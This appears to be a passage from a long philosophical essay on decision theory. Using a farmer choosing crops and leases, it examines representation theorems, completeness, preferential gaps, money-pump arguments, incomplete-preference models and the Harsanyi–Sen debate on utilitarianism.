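The draw matters because the proof places a hyperplane against a convex set of policies, and the set is convex only if a mixture is worth the average of its parts. The observations matter even to an agent who never randomises. With the forecast that is right 80% of the time, planting rice after a wet forecast and sorghum after a dry one dominated always planting maize. But if the farmer follows Buchak's theory with r(p) = p², she values that policy at 0.8² × 10 = 6.4 in both kinds of year. Maize is worth more than that in a wet year and less in a dry one, so neither policy dominates the other.

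We could avoid both averages by forbidding randomisation and treating the accuracy of the forecast as part of the state. Dominance would then depend only on the order of the outcomes, so squaring the utilities would not affect it. But barley would again be undominated even though no prior makes it optimal, so the theorem would fail.

The theorem therefore can't persuade someone who doubts that we should average utilities when the chances are known. It is more useful to a farmer who accepts von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for wheels and tickets but doesn't know how to choose when the outcome depends on rain. If she also avoids dominated policies, the complete class theorem shows that her choices fit at least one probability of a wet year. Anscombe and Aumann similarly use a roulette wheel to measure utilities, then add further conditions to derive probabilities for events such as the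 result of a horse race.

Anscombe and Aumann require a full ranking of acts, including independence. Wald's theorem has weaker assumptions and a weaker conclusion. Its prior describes the farmer's policy and need not match what she believes. If she is 90% sure of a wet year and still plants maize, her choice isn't a mistake by the theorem's standard, because no policy dominates maize. The theorem implies only that she acts like someone who is less sure of rain.

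### Whether representing utility measures value

This would matter less if a number that represents an agent's preferences among lotteries also measured how good the outcomes are. The cautious farmer would then have no separate 6 to compare with her 8. Economists and philosophers have argued over this mainly in connection with utilitarianism, the view that one situation is better overall than another if and only if it contains more total wellbeing.

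In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi offered two theorems in support of utilitarianism. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the aggregation theorem in terms of a ranking of lotteries for each person and another ranking for overall goodness. Suppose each ranking satisfies the axioms of expected utility. Suppose also that a lottery is at least as good overall as another if it is at least as good for everyone, and better overall if it is also better for someone. Then we can express overall goodness as the sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, with suitable units. In the other theorem, an impartial observer ranks situations as if he had an equal chance of being each person in them, which leads him to add these utilities too.

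The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, while utilitarians add up wellbeing. A person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities rank outcomes in the same order as her wellbeing, but the theorems don't show that differences in utility match differences in wellbeing. For example, a modest harvest might give each of two cautious farmers a wellbeing of 4 and a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility of 6, with the worst and best harvests at 0 and 10 on both scales. If we can either give both farmers the modest harvest or give one the best and the other the worst, Harsanyi's sums are 12 for the equal division and 10 for the unequal one, so the equal division is better. The sums of wellbeing are 8 and 10, so a utilitarian who adds up wellbeing would choose the unequal division.

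Harsanyi thought this was a quarrel about words. He argued that if Sen agreed that policy should maximise a sum of these utilities, then refusing to call them welfare was a "camouflage operation". Sen had earlier written an imaginary conversation about where welfare numbers come from. The speaker who represents him says that his own numbers come from introspection and that his opponent's presumably do too.

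Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that economists who rejected utilitarianism on principle tended to endorse Sen's critique without examining it further, while those who used utilitarian methods made little effort to answer it. The critique's popularity is therefore weak evidence that it is right. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) conceded that the philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse had rightly pointed to a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he did not think their proposal settled the normative question.

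Broome calls the following claim "Bernoulli's hypothesis": one prospect is at least as good for a person as another if and only if it gives her at least as great an expectation of her good. If the hypothesis is true, von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities derived from what is good for her also measure how good each outcome is for her. Broome doubts that our intuitive grasp of good is precise enough to serve as a separate scale, although the hypothesis seems to make a bold claim about risk by leaving no room for caution about one's own good. Von Neumann and Morgenstern made a similar suggestion by analogy with temperatures, which physicists could at first only put in order, until the theory of heat gave meaning to the differences between them.

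Greaves develops this into a defence of Harsanyi. She imagines movers who ask whether a cubic package "twice as big" as another needs a doorway twice as wide. The question has no answer until someone says whether "big" refers to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume. All three measures put the packages in the same order. She tentatively suggests that early utilitarians used "wellbeing" in the same unsettled way. If so, Harsanyi could give the word a more exact meaning without changing the subject, and his dispute with Sen and Weymark is about semantics.

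That may be right about the word "wellbeing", but it doesn't help the cautious farmer. Her 6 came from definite questions about how strongly she preferred some harvests to others, and her 8 from definite questions about lotteries. Whichever we call wellbeing, she still has to decide which to average when she plants.

The dispute affects Savage's theorem only in its interpretation. Sen can accept that a farmer who satisfies the postulates maximises the expectation of some function, but deny that this function measures what her harvests are worth to her. On Harsanyi's view the function does measure this, so she maximises expected value in the ordinary sense.

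This question matters more for Peterson's argument. If Sen is right, a separate scale may exist, but the farmer can accept it and still refuse to trade its units one for one between a good year and a bad one. Peterson's fourth axiom then needs a defence that he hasn't given. If the scale gets its meaning from lotteries, the axiom holds, but only because the numbers were chosen so that averaging works. Under his argument, the cautious farmer should then include her 8 in the average, which she was already doing.

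The complete class theorem can be applied without answering this question, because it works with utilities that only represent the farmer's preferences among lotteries. If she accepts von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, averaging those utilities within each state is already justified. If a statistician uses a measure of wellbeing instead, a farmer who is cautious about wellbeing could deliberately prefer a dominated policy because it exposes her to less risk within each state.

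## Checking what an assumed preference ordering already contains

If utilities only represent preferences, they add nothing to those preferences, and the charge of assuming an optimiser applies to the assumed preferences instead. Savage's P1 requires the farmer to have a complete and transitive ranking of acts. Whether an agent with such a ranking is already an optimiser depends on what we mean by "optimiser".

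### Three senses of "optimiser"

An "optimiser" can mean someone who chooses an option she ranks at least as high as every alternative, someone whose choices maximise some number, or someone who maximises an expectation, as expected utility theory requires.

A complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options always has a best option. The farmer can find it by comparing two options, keeping the better one, comparing that with the next, and so on. Completeness ensures that she can rank each pair, and transitivity ensures that the final option is at least as good as those she discarded early on.

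The ranking also provides numbers to maximise. For each option, we count how many options it is at least as good as, including itself. If she ranks maize first, barley next, and rice and sorghum equal last, maize gets 4, barley 3, and rice and sorghum 2 each. But these numbers only represent the order, so 100, 3, −7 and −7 would represent it equally well.

A farmer who follows maximin ranks acts completely and transitively by the utility of their worst outcome, but she doesn't maximise an expectation. If (10, 0) stands for a utility of 10 in wet years and 0 in dry years, she finds (10, 0) and (0, 10) each exactly as good as (0, 0). If she were maximising an expectation, an extra 10 would therefore add nothing in either kind of year, and (10, 10) would be no better than (0, 0). Yet she ranks (10, 10) higher, so she satisfies P1 but violates P2.

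The objection is right that Savage assumes an agent who can pick a best option from any finite list. He derives averaging over states from his other postulates, and von Neumann and Morgenstern similarly need independence and continuity in addition to an ordering.

### An ordering that no utility function represents

With infinitely many options, an agent can have a preference ordering without a number to maximise. Suppose the farmer always prefers the harvest with more grain, and prefers more straw only when two harvests contain the same amount of grain. This ranking is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way. It is complete and transitive, and she can pick the best harvest from any finite list. But if grain and straw can come in any amount, no utility function represents the ranking, as the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1954.

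To see why, suppose there were such a function. For each amount of grain, a harvest with a tonne of straw would have a higher utility than one with no straw, so we could pick a fraction between the two utilities. A harvest with more grain beats one with less, whatever the straw, so a larger amount of grain would have a larger fraction, and no two amounts would share one. That is impossible, because we can write all the fractions in one endless list but can't do this for all the amounts of grain.

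She can extend her ranking to lotteries by comparing expected grain, with expected straw as the tie-breaker. This ranking satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence but violates continuity. She prefers a tonne of grain with a tonne of straw to a tonne of grain alone, but she prefers a tonne of grain with any chance of a second tonne of grain, however small, to both.

### Preferential gaps

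Completeness is a stronger assumption than it may seem, because it rules out preferential gaps. If the farmer doesn't prefer either of two options, she may be indifferent, which means she ranks each at least as high as the other. But she may instead have a preferential gap, which means she ranks neither at least as high as the other.

We can tell indifference from a preferential gap by slightly improving one option. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley imagines someone choosing between two pots that each contain ten dollar bills. Adding a dollar to either pot makes her prefer that pot, so she was indifferent between the original two. She may also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she still has no preference when a dollar is added to the egg, she has a preferential gap.

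Now suppose the farmer wants to rent a plot of land, and she judges each plot by how well it would feed her family this year and how well it would keep its soil for her children. She prefers one plot to another only if it is at least as good by both standards and better by at least one.

| Lease | Food | Soil |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 2 |
| A minus (plot A without its best corner) | 4 | 1 |
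| B | 2 | 5 |

She prefers A to A minus. She has no preference between A and B, because A is better for food and B is better for soil, and she has no preference between A minus and B for the same reason. If she were indifferent between A and B, transitivity would require her to prefer B to A minus. She doesn't, so her preference ordering has a gap between A and B.

The farmer still has to sign a lease, but that doesn't make her preferences complete. She could choose by tossing a coin, and her choice then wouldn't show how she ranks the leases. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises this problem with the data used to align AI systems with human values. People usually have to say which of two answers they prefer and can't call them incomparable, which can make a fully rational person look irrational. The farmer might choose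 A minus over B one day and B over A the next, as if she preferred the smaller plot to the whole.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends completeness against the complaint that nobody can rank every possible pair of options. He takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options if one compared them. Similarly, a calculator can work out the sum of any two numbers without storing every sum. This makes completeness less demanding, but it doesn't help with the farmer, who has already compared A with B and still has no ranking.

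### Thornley's critique

Thornley disputes the claim that theorems show an agent will pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent her as maximising expected utility. A strategy here is a series of choices, and dominance compares strategies in every respect the agent cares about instead of state by state. He is responding to an argument that advanced AI systems will come to maximise expected utility because they would otherwise lose things they value.

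Savage's theorem, he points out, connects the postulates with an expected utility representation and doesn't mention dominated strategies. A farmer with gaps in her preferences violates P1 and so has no such representation, but it doesn't follow that she loses anything.

The complete class theorem is about dominance, but Thornley objects that it assumes preferences that are already complete and transitive. Without completeness, the agent has no real-valued utility function, so we can't write her policy as the list of numbers that the hyperplane proof needs.

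This theorem assumes that the farmer has a complete ranking of what can happen to her within each kind of year. She doesn't need to rank maize against rice overall, since dominance leaves them unranked and the theorem still applies. The theorem then shows that some complete ranking across the kinds of year fits her policy.

Several commenters thought Thornley's dispute was only about words, since every theorem has assumptions. He and one of his critics agreed that if an agent has complete and transitive preferences and doesn't pursue dominated strategies, we can represent her as maximising expected utility. But Buchak's agent can meet both conditions and still have Allais's preferences, so the claim also needs the assumption that she averages utility over known chances.

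### A money pump for completeness

Those who want to derive completeness instead of assuming it usually rely on a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by her own standards. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested one for gaps in 1997. The farmer holds lease A, and a neighbour offers her B for it. If she accepts, he will offer her A minus for B. She may accept both trades, because she doesn't prefer A to B or B to A minus. She would then have A minus when she could have kept A, and the neighbour would have gained the best corner of her plot for nothing.

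Her preferences allow this loss but don't require it. Thornley proposes a policy to prevent it: never choose anything worse than an option already turned down. Once she has given up A for B, she refuses to trade B for A minus. This doesn't go against her preferences, since she never preferred A minus to B.

The policy never makes her act against a preference if she knows what choices are coming and can predict what she will choose. Suppose she turned down A and now has to choose between D, which is worse than A, and E. The policy tells her to take E, which goes against her preferences only if E is worse than D. But then E is also worse than A, so everything she could get by giving up A was worse than A, and with that foresight she would have kept A.

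A commenter found a case that the policy handles badly. Suppose the farmer gives up a healthy goat for a lottery ticket that is clearly the better prospect, and the ticket loses. Someone then offers her a slightly lame goat. The policy forbids her to take it because she has turned down a healthy one. Thornley accepted the point and restricted the policy to cases where she hasn't learned anything about how a gamble turned out. She may now end up with the lame goat when she could have had the healthy one, but only through bad luck.

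Missed gains are harder to prevent. John Wentworth suggested that an agent with gaps in her preferences should trade only for something she prefers to what she has. Suppose the neighbour offers B for A, and would then offer A plus, which is plot A with an extra corner, for B. A farmer who follows Wentworth's rule refuses B and never gets A plus. Thornley raises this against Wentworth, but Thornley's own policy concerns only options she has already turned down, so it doesn't require her to accept B either. To see that she should accept B, she needs to compare whole plans.

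Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (not the Peterson of the direct argument), supplies such a rule. At each point the agent considers the plans still open to her and picks any acceptable one that no other available plan beat when she started. Petersen proves that an agent who follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, including in a broad class of problems where she is uncertain what will happen. The proofs need only a condition weaker than transitivity, that no chain of "at least as good as" comparisons containing a strict preference leads back to its start.

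### Gustafsson's forcing version

Gustafsson argues that gaps can compel an agent to accept a loss. He begins with Chang's trades. Going from A to B and then to A minus is irrational, because the farmer knew about both offers and could have kept A. An irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice. Trading B for A minus can't be the irrational one, because she doesn't prefer B to A minus, and Gustafsson assumes that options she can no longer reach don't affect whether a choice is rational (Decision-Tree Separability). So the irrational choice was giving up A. It was irrational even if she would have stopped at B, since the rationality of a choice can't depend on what she actually goes on to do.

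The resulting rule of precaution protects her from Chang's trades but exposes her to another series. The neighbour makes up to four offers for lease A and stops once she accepts one.

| Offer | Lease she gets if she accepts | Food | Soil |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A minus | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | A without its two best corners | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | B | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | B minus (plot B without its best corner) | 1 | 4 |

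We reason backwards from the last offer. At offer 4 she can accept B minus or refuse and keep A. She has no preference between them, so she might do either. At offer 3 she can have B, while refusing might lead to B minus, which is worse, and can't lead to anything she prefers to B. By precaution she accepts B. At offer 2 she is therefore choosing between (3, 0) and B, and might take either. At offer 1 she can have A minus, while refusing might leave her with (3, 0) and can't lead to anything she prefers to A minus. So she accepts A minus, although she could have kept A by refusing all four offers.

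Thornley's farmer can safely refuse all four offers. If she refuses B, she won't accept B minus afterwards, so refusing at offer 3 means keeping A. Another commenter objects that precaution treats a gap like a tie, letting even the smallest risk settle the choice. Suppose that refusing B gives her A with probability 99% and B minus with probability 1%. Refusing then scores an average of 4.96 for food and 2.02 for soil, while B scores 2 for food and 5 for soil. Since B isn't better by both standards, it is unclear why a slight risk of B minus should decide the matter.

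The disagreement is about separability, the principle that options a person has already given up don't affect what she can rationally choose now. In its favour, a lease the farmer gave up last week can't feed anyone now, so two farmers with the same preferences and the same offers should have the same rational choices. With Allais's preferences, sticking to the original plan meant acting against a preference the agent had at the time. The farmer with two standards never has to do that. She only has to remember what she refused and use it to choose between options that her preferences leave open. Gustafsson's argument is therefore weaker against gaps in preferences than the similar argument is against Allais's choices.

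### Can money pumps complete the theorem?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Thornley by combining a money pump with the complete class theorem. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, he can charge her a penny for each trade round the cycle, so he argues that her preferences should be transitive. If she can't compare two goods, he can swap them in whichever direction helps him take her money, and he expects her not to object because she has no preference between them. Having argued for transitivity and completeness, he uses the complete class theorem to finish the case for expected utility.

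Another commenter replied that an agent may well object to swapping things she can't compare, and Thornley's policy tells her when to object. Yudkowsky also argued that an agent loses out whenever she forgoes free money, even if nobody uses her as a money pump, but gaps in her preferences don't require her to forgo it. If plot B were improved to score 6 and 8, the farmer would trade A for it.

The argument for transitivity also has a gap. *From Axioms to Algorithms* gives the usual defence, that preference cycles would lead to exploitation. But Thornley notes that this argument rules out only cycles of strict preference, whereas the theorems need transitivity of "at least as good as".

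Gustafsson's example is a person who can't taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in her coffee, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three and prefers three. If she cares only about taste, she is indifferent between one and two lumps, and between two and three. Her preferences therefore aren't transitive, even though they contain no strict cycle.

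He turns them into a cycle by adding small charges. Suppose one lump is free, two cost a cent and three cost two cents. She prefers three lumps at two cents to one free lump, because the sweeter taste is worth more than two cents to her. She also prefers one free lump to two at a cent, and two at a cent to three at two cents, because the lumps in each pair taste the same to her. The argument relies on completeness, because a one-cent charge is sure to turn indifference into a preference but may not do so when the options are incomparable.

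Thornley concedes more about a case that combines the two. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. If she picks C, she'll pay a penny for B and another for A, and end up with A, having paid two pence. If she foresees this, she'll take A at the outset and would pay a penny to do so, although she might happily have picked C without the later trades. Thornley is inclined to call this irrational, though not dominated, and he has become less sure that we should assume an artificial agent knows its future trades.

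### Fitting the policy without fitting the preferences

The farmer's two standards play the same mathematical role as two states in the complete class theorem, so we can look for a weight w on food and 1 − w on soil that gives her choice the highest weighted sum.

| Lease | w = 1/4 | w = 1/2 | w = 3/4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.75 | 3.5 | 4.25 |
| A minus | 1.75 | 2.5 | 3.25 |
| B | 4.25 | 3.5 | 2.75 |

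Whether she signs for A or B, she maximises a weighted sum. She acts like someone whose w is at least 1/2 if she signs for A, and at most 1/2 if she signs for B. But no single weight represents her preferences. A scores 1 more than A minus whatever the weight, so B can't tie with both, and the weighted sum implies a preference that she doesn't have.

As with barley, the result depends on averaging. A lease with scores of (3, 3) maximises no weighted sum, although neither A nor B dominates it. If she averages within each standard, a fair coin toss between A and B scores (3.5, 3.5) and does dominate it. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, gives a reason to resist preferring the coin toss. It seems odd to prefer it to (3, 3) when she prefers neither of its prizes to (3, 3). The principle of Negative Dominance rules this out by requiring that she prefer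 one gamble to another only if she prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. Lederman shows that, given natural constraints on incomplete preferences, the principle conflicts with independence. An agent who keeps Negative Dominance and weakens independence may choose (3, 3), and then no weights fit even her policy.

An agent who does average has to coordinate her choices. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the farmer chooses between A minus and B or between A and B. If she plans to take A minus in the first case and B in the second, her average scores are (3, 3). Taking B in the first case and A in the second would give her (3.5, 3.5), so the first plan is dominated. No single weight w justifies both choices in that plan either, since choosing A minus over B requires a w of at least 2/3 and choosing B over A requires a w of at most 1/2. One commenter conjectured that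 an agent with gaps in her preferences who avoids dominated plans acts as if she had picked a utility function at random and then stuck to it. Thornley thought this sounded right. He also accepts that after a wide enough variety of decisions, an agent who follows his policy must act as if her preferences were complete, though this may take a very long time or never happen.

Petersen denies that this makes the preferences themselves complete. A hungry and thirsty mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but both destinations were permissible at the start. Petersen also proves that, in problems without chance events, agents who meet options they hadn't foreseen always leave some sets of options uncompared. A commenter under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the agent still completes her preferences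 under the rule, but does so at the start, when she picks her plan.

The commenter is right that a single weight is enough to predict the farmer's choices after she has made her plan, but not how she would respond to a better offer before she has made it. If B improved from (2, 5) to (2.1, 5.1), someone with a weight of exactly 1/2 would certainly choose B, while the farmer might still choose A.

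### Representations without completeness

A theory can drop completeness and still keep probabilities and utilities. In 1962 Aumann developed a utility theory in which a preferred lottery always has a higher expected utility, but a higher expected utility doesn't imply a preference. Any weight strictly between 0 and 1 gives the farmer with two standards such a utility function. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok instead used a set of utility functions, so that one lottery is at least as good as another if and only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

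The economist Truman Bewley applied the same idea of unanimity to beliefs. Suppose the farmer has a single utility function but thinks the probability of a wet year could be anything from 0.4 to 0.7. Maize is better than sorghum at every probability in this range, so she prefers it. Maize has a higher expected utility than rice at 0.4 (6.4 against 4) but a lower one at 0.7 (6.7 against 7), so she has a gap between them. Bewley adds that an agent with a gap stays with what she already has.

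Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, and later Tsogbadral Galaabaatar and Edi Karni, let beliefs and tastes vary together. They represent the agent by a set of pairs, each consisting of a probability function and a utility function. Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, measure how much of the incompleteness in an agent's preferences comes from her beliefs and how much from her tastes.

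Dropping completeness from the usual axioms isn't enough to guarantee such pairs of a probability and a utility function. According to Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences*, deleting it from Anscombe and Aumann's system gives a convex set of expected utilities in which an outcome may have different utilities in different states. At least one member is a pair whose utilities are the same in every state, but a stronger axiom is needed to ensure that all members are. The farmer with two standards, for example, might give food a weight of 0.4 and soil 0.1 in wet years, but food 0.1 and soil 0.4 in dry years. No probability of rain combined with one fixed pair of weights produces these four numbers. Duarte (2026), in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation*, encounters a similar problem when extending the theory to acts whose outcomes are quantum-mechanical quantities.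 With an extra condition, each utility again combines a probability over states with one fixed way of valuing outcomes, and a family of such pairs represents the agent.

Some recent work drops transitivity as well. Bewley's rule ranks one act at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every prior, which gives a transitive but incomplete ordering. "Justifiable" preferences require this under only one prior, so they are complete but not transitive. With the farmer's range of 0.4 to 0.7, they rank sorghum at least as good as rice (at 0.4) and rice at least as good as maize (at 0.7), but sorghum is worse than maize throughout the range. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) studies a more general class that may violate both completeness and transitivity, and connects the degree of rationality to how the agent processes her uncertainty. *Ever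 since Ellsberg* (2026) finds both violations together in experimental data. Models that allow for both are coherent in principle, but nobody has yet put one in the form that standard theories of risk share and tested it.

### Completeness in Peterson's utilities

Peterson doesn't list completeness among his four axioms, but his starting point implies it. He gives every outcome a real-valued utility, and then gives every act a real number as its value. Of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so every pair of outcomes is comparable, and so is every pair of acts. A farmer who can't say whether lease A is better than lease B can't supply these numbers.

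She could still use his argument for each standard separately. If a coin decides between A and B, her food scores are 5 and 2, and levelling replaces both with 3.5. Her soil scores are 2 and 5, which also level to 3.5. She has to accept the trade-off principle for food and for soil, but never has to say how much soil would make up for a loss of food. The value of an act is then a pair of expected scores. She still has no preference between A and B, but she prefers the coin toss to a lease worth (3, 3), which violates Negative Dominance.

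## Choosing a crop with each result

Suppose the farmer has to sow tomorrow and hasn't decided what to plant. Savage's postulates require her preferences among acts to be consistent, but those include her preference between maize and rice, which she hasn't formed yet. Any of the four crops can come first if the rest of her ranking is consistent with that. Even barley can, if her answers about lotteries give its harvests utilities of 9 in a wet year and 5 in a dry one instead of 8 and 3. At even odds, its expected utility is then 7, against 6.5 for maize.

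The other two arguments start from the utilities in her table.

| Crop | Value on Peterson's argument, at even odds | Status under the complete class theorem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maize | 6.5 | Undominated |
| Barley | 5.5 | Dominated by a mixture of rice and maize |
| Rice | 5 | Undominated |
| Sorghum | 5 | Undominated |

Only Peterson's argument picks out a single crop.

### Peterson's complaint

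Peterson's textbook describes a woman who wonders whether to divorce her husband. She is in the same position as the farmer, because Savage's method requires her to rank the divorce before it can help her. *A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory* quotes the passage, in which Peterson adds that if her ranking is consistent, she may do whatever she likes, "no matter what her beliefs and desires actually are". She could stay even if she were convinced that she would be happier alone, as long as her other preferences fit with wanting to stay.

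Peterson thinks this gets the order of explanation wrong. An act is worth choosing because of what it is likely to lead to and how good that would be, so the farmer's preference for the act should come last. Easwaran agrees, arguing that on the orthodox view, having certain probabilities and utilities just consists in having preferences that fit them, so nobody could fail to maximise expected utility. If a calculation favours maize and the farmer prefers rice, a follower of Savage concludes that the calculation used probabilities or utilities that aren't hers. Easwaran adds that many philosophers think beliefs should aim at the truth. The farmer's probability of rain should then depend on the rainfall records, and it is hard to see how an inconsistency among her bets bears on that.

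### Building preferences from states and outcomes

Easwaran therefore starts with probabilities and outcomes and works out which preferences an agent ought to have. He begins with a few required preferences and adds cases in which she ought to be indifferent. If she ought to prefer A to B, and ought to be indifferent between B and C, then she ought to prefer A to C.

His first step is a strict form of dominance, which requires her to prefer one act to another if it is better in every state. This doesn't rank any of the four crops above another.

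The second step lets her swap equally probable states. At even odds, rice at (10, 0) and sorghum at (0, 10) offer the same harvest values with the same probabilities, so she ought to be indifferent between them. She can make this comparison without knowing how much better one harvest is than another.

The third step uses the differences between outcomes. She ought to be indifferent between two acts if one is better by some amount in one event, worse by the same amount in an equally probable event, and the same in every other event. Rice is then as good as (5, 5), which is 5 lower than rice in a wet year and 5 higher in a dry one. Maize, at (7, 6), is better than (5, 5) in both kinds of year, so she ought to prefer maize to rice. Barley, at (8, 3), is as good as (6, 5), which is worse than maize in both kinds of year, so she ought to prefer maize to barley. Barley is also as good as (5.5,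 5.5), which is better than (5, 5) in both, so she ought to prefer barley to rice.

Easwaran's method ranks all four crops. He describes Peterson as aiming only to identify the best options, but he wants the full ranking because some mistakes are worse than others. He also proves that the required preferences don't conflict, which Savage assumes when he postulates a transitive ordering. Later steps never reverse a preference from an earlier one, so the farmer can rely on an unfinished ranking. The agent doesn't need preferences over thousands of imaginary acts, because the theory only describes what she ought to prefer if she considered them.

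The method also applies to some acts whose expected utility is infinite. For example, it requires indifference between a St Petersburg game that ends when a coin lands heads and one that ends when it lands tails. Adding one unit to every prize in one of the games makes that game better. Expected utility theory can't make either comparison.

However, to avoid a contradiction, Easwaran has to give up the usual, less strict form of dominance and keep only the strict form. Suppose an infinitely thin dart hits a random point on a line, and an act is worth 0 wherever it lands. Adding 1 on the left half, including the midpoint, and subtracting 1 on the right half doesn't change how good the act is, because the two events are equally probable. For the same reason, it makes no difference if we then add 1 on the right half, this time including the midpoint, and subtract 1 on the rest of the left half.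 But the act is now worth 2 at the midpoint and 0 everywhere else, so it is better than the original by the less strict form of dominance. The problem doesn't arise with finitely many equally probable states.

A cautious farmer can reject Easwaran's third step for the same reason she can reject Peterson's trade-off principle. Easwaran suggests that a modified trade-off rule might accommodate her. He leaves open which facts about a person determine the differences between her outcomes, and admits that the search for an answer might lead back to representation theorems.

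### Letting settled preferences guide unsettled ones

Followers of Savage can reply that the farmer doesn't have to start with the crops. *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited* describes the representation theorem as partly descriptive and partly normative. An agent's preferences among a substantial subset of acts determine her probabilities and values, which then determine her preferences among the rest.

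Suppose the farmer can't decide between maize and rice but is sure about some simpler choices. There are eight equally probable tickets. She would rather win a prize on four of them than win it if the year is wet, but would rather win it if the year is wet than on three of them. Her probability p for a wet year is therefore between 3/8 and 1/2. She would also rather have the maize harvest of a wet year than a 60% chance of the best harvest, with the worst harvest otherwise, and would rather have the maize harvest of a dry year than a 50% chance. So the two maize harvests have utilities above 6 and 5. Maize is worth more than

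6p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + p,

and rice is worth 10p. Maize is ahead by more than 5 − 9p, which is at least 0.5 because p is no more than 1/2. If she accepts Savage's postulates, she has to prefer maize to rice, although she never gave an exact probability or utility.

We can't yet tell from her answers whether maize is better than sorghum. If p is 3/8, sorghum is worth 6.25, and we know only that maize is worth more than 5.375. A single finer comparison could settle it. If she would rather bet on a wet year than on 15 of 32 tickets, p is above 0.468, so sorghum is worth less than 5.32 and maize more than 5.46.

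Easwaran shares the two doubts raised in Peterson's textbook. The farmer's first answers may be too few to settle the rest, and she may have no reason to keep them. The second doubt is weak if she is undecided between maize and rice, because she then has no preference between them that could override her answers about tickets.

Whether the first doubt applies depends on the problem. The woman considering divorce may have no easier questions to start from, because comparing life alone with a gamble between the best and worst marriages could be as hard as deciding whether to leave. A commenter under *A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory* thinks she could combine two approaches. Savage's method extrapolates from her judgements about individual cases. In the approach that the commenter thinks Peterson prefers, she separates the things she wants, such as company and independence, and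 considers how she would trade one for another. She could use each approach to check the other.

A farmer with Allais's preferences violates Savage's postulates and has no expected utility representation, so on his definition she has no probabilities to guide her. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) builds on Savage's theorem to prove a representation theorem that makes much weaker assumptions about rationality. It argues that we can then assign precise probabilities to partly irrational agents and that decision theory can give them useful advice.

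### Whether the numbers describe her mind

The theorem doesn't show that a farmer who satisfies the postulates has the beliefs and desires in the representation. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that one can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger but still acts to keep her safe. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, although they no longer describe what he believes or wants.

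The same gap limits the advice the postulates can support. Suppose the farmer believes that wet and dry years are equally likely and values harvests as in the table, but prefers rice to maize. If all her other preferences fit a probability of 0.8 for a wet year, she satisfies every postulate. Her preference for rice is the opposite of what her beliefs and values support, but the postulates give us no reason to object to it.

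The philosopher Lyle Zynda showed that even the probabilities in the representation are optional. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, argues that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless we simply assume the expected utility framework. For example, we can replace each probability p with a degree of belief

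b = 9p + 1,

which runs from 1 for an impossible event to 10 for a certain one. These numbers don't add up like probabilities. At even odds, a wet year and a dry year each get 5.5, which makes 11, but the certain event that the year is one or the other gets 10. We now change the decision rule to match. For each state, we multiply the utility of the outcome by b and subtract the utility once. Since b − 1 = 9p, the total is

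Σ (b(s) × u(f(s)) − u(f(s))) = 9 × Σ P(s) × u(f(s)).

| Crop | Expected utility | Value under the new rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maize | 6.5 | 58.5 |
| Barley | 5.5 | 49.5 |
| Rice | 5 | 45 |
| Sorghum | 5 | 45 |

Every value is nine times the expected utility, so we can't tell from the farmer's preferences whether she has probabilities and maximises expected utility, or has beliefs on the new scale and maximises something else.

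This may just be a change of units, like measuring temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that using the range from 0 to 1 to represent strength of belief is a convention, and that we could have chosen another range. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* starts from Zynda's example and proposes an account of when two representations express the same thing.

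A scale that also changes the relative sizes of the gaps between beliefs is harder to dismiss. Meacham and Weisberg use 1/(1 − p) − 2, which puts events in the same order as p does. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 become 0, 8 and 98, so the second gap, which was smaller than the first, is now far larger. They use this scale against the philosopher David Christensen, who holds that someone who thinks one event more likely than another ought to prefer betting a desirable prize on it. Christensen argues that only probabilities can satisfy this norm given preferences like the farmer's, but any scale that keeps events in the same order also satisfies it.

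Zynda accepts that only the features common to all such scales are real, so the farmer can think rain more likely than locusts but not *much* more likely. Meacham and Weisberg think that gives up too much. A person hardly needs to deliberate before betting on 2 + 2 = 4 instead of on George W. Bush being an alien, but would think harder about whether to bet on Bush or Dick Cheney being an alien. This is partly because the first two propositions differ much more in how likely they seem.

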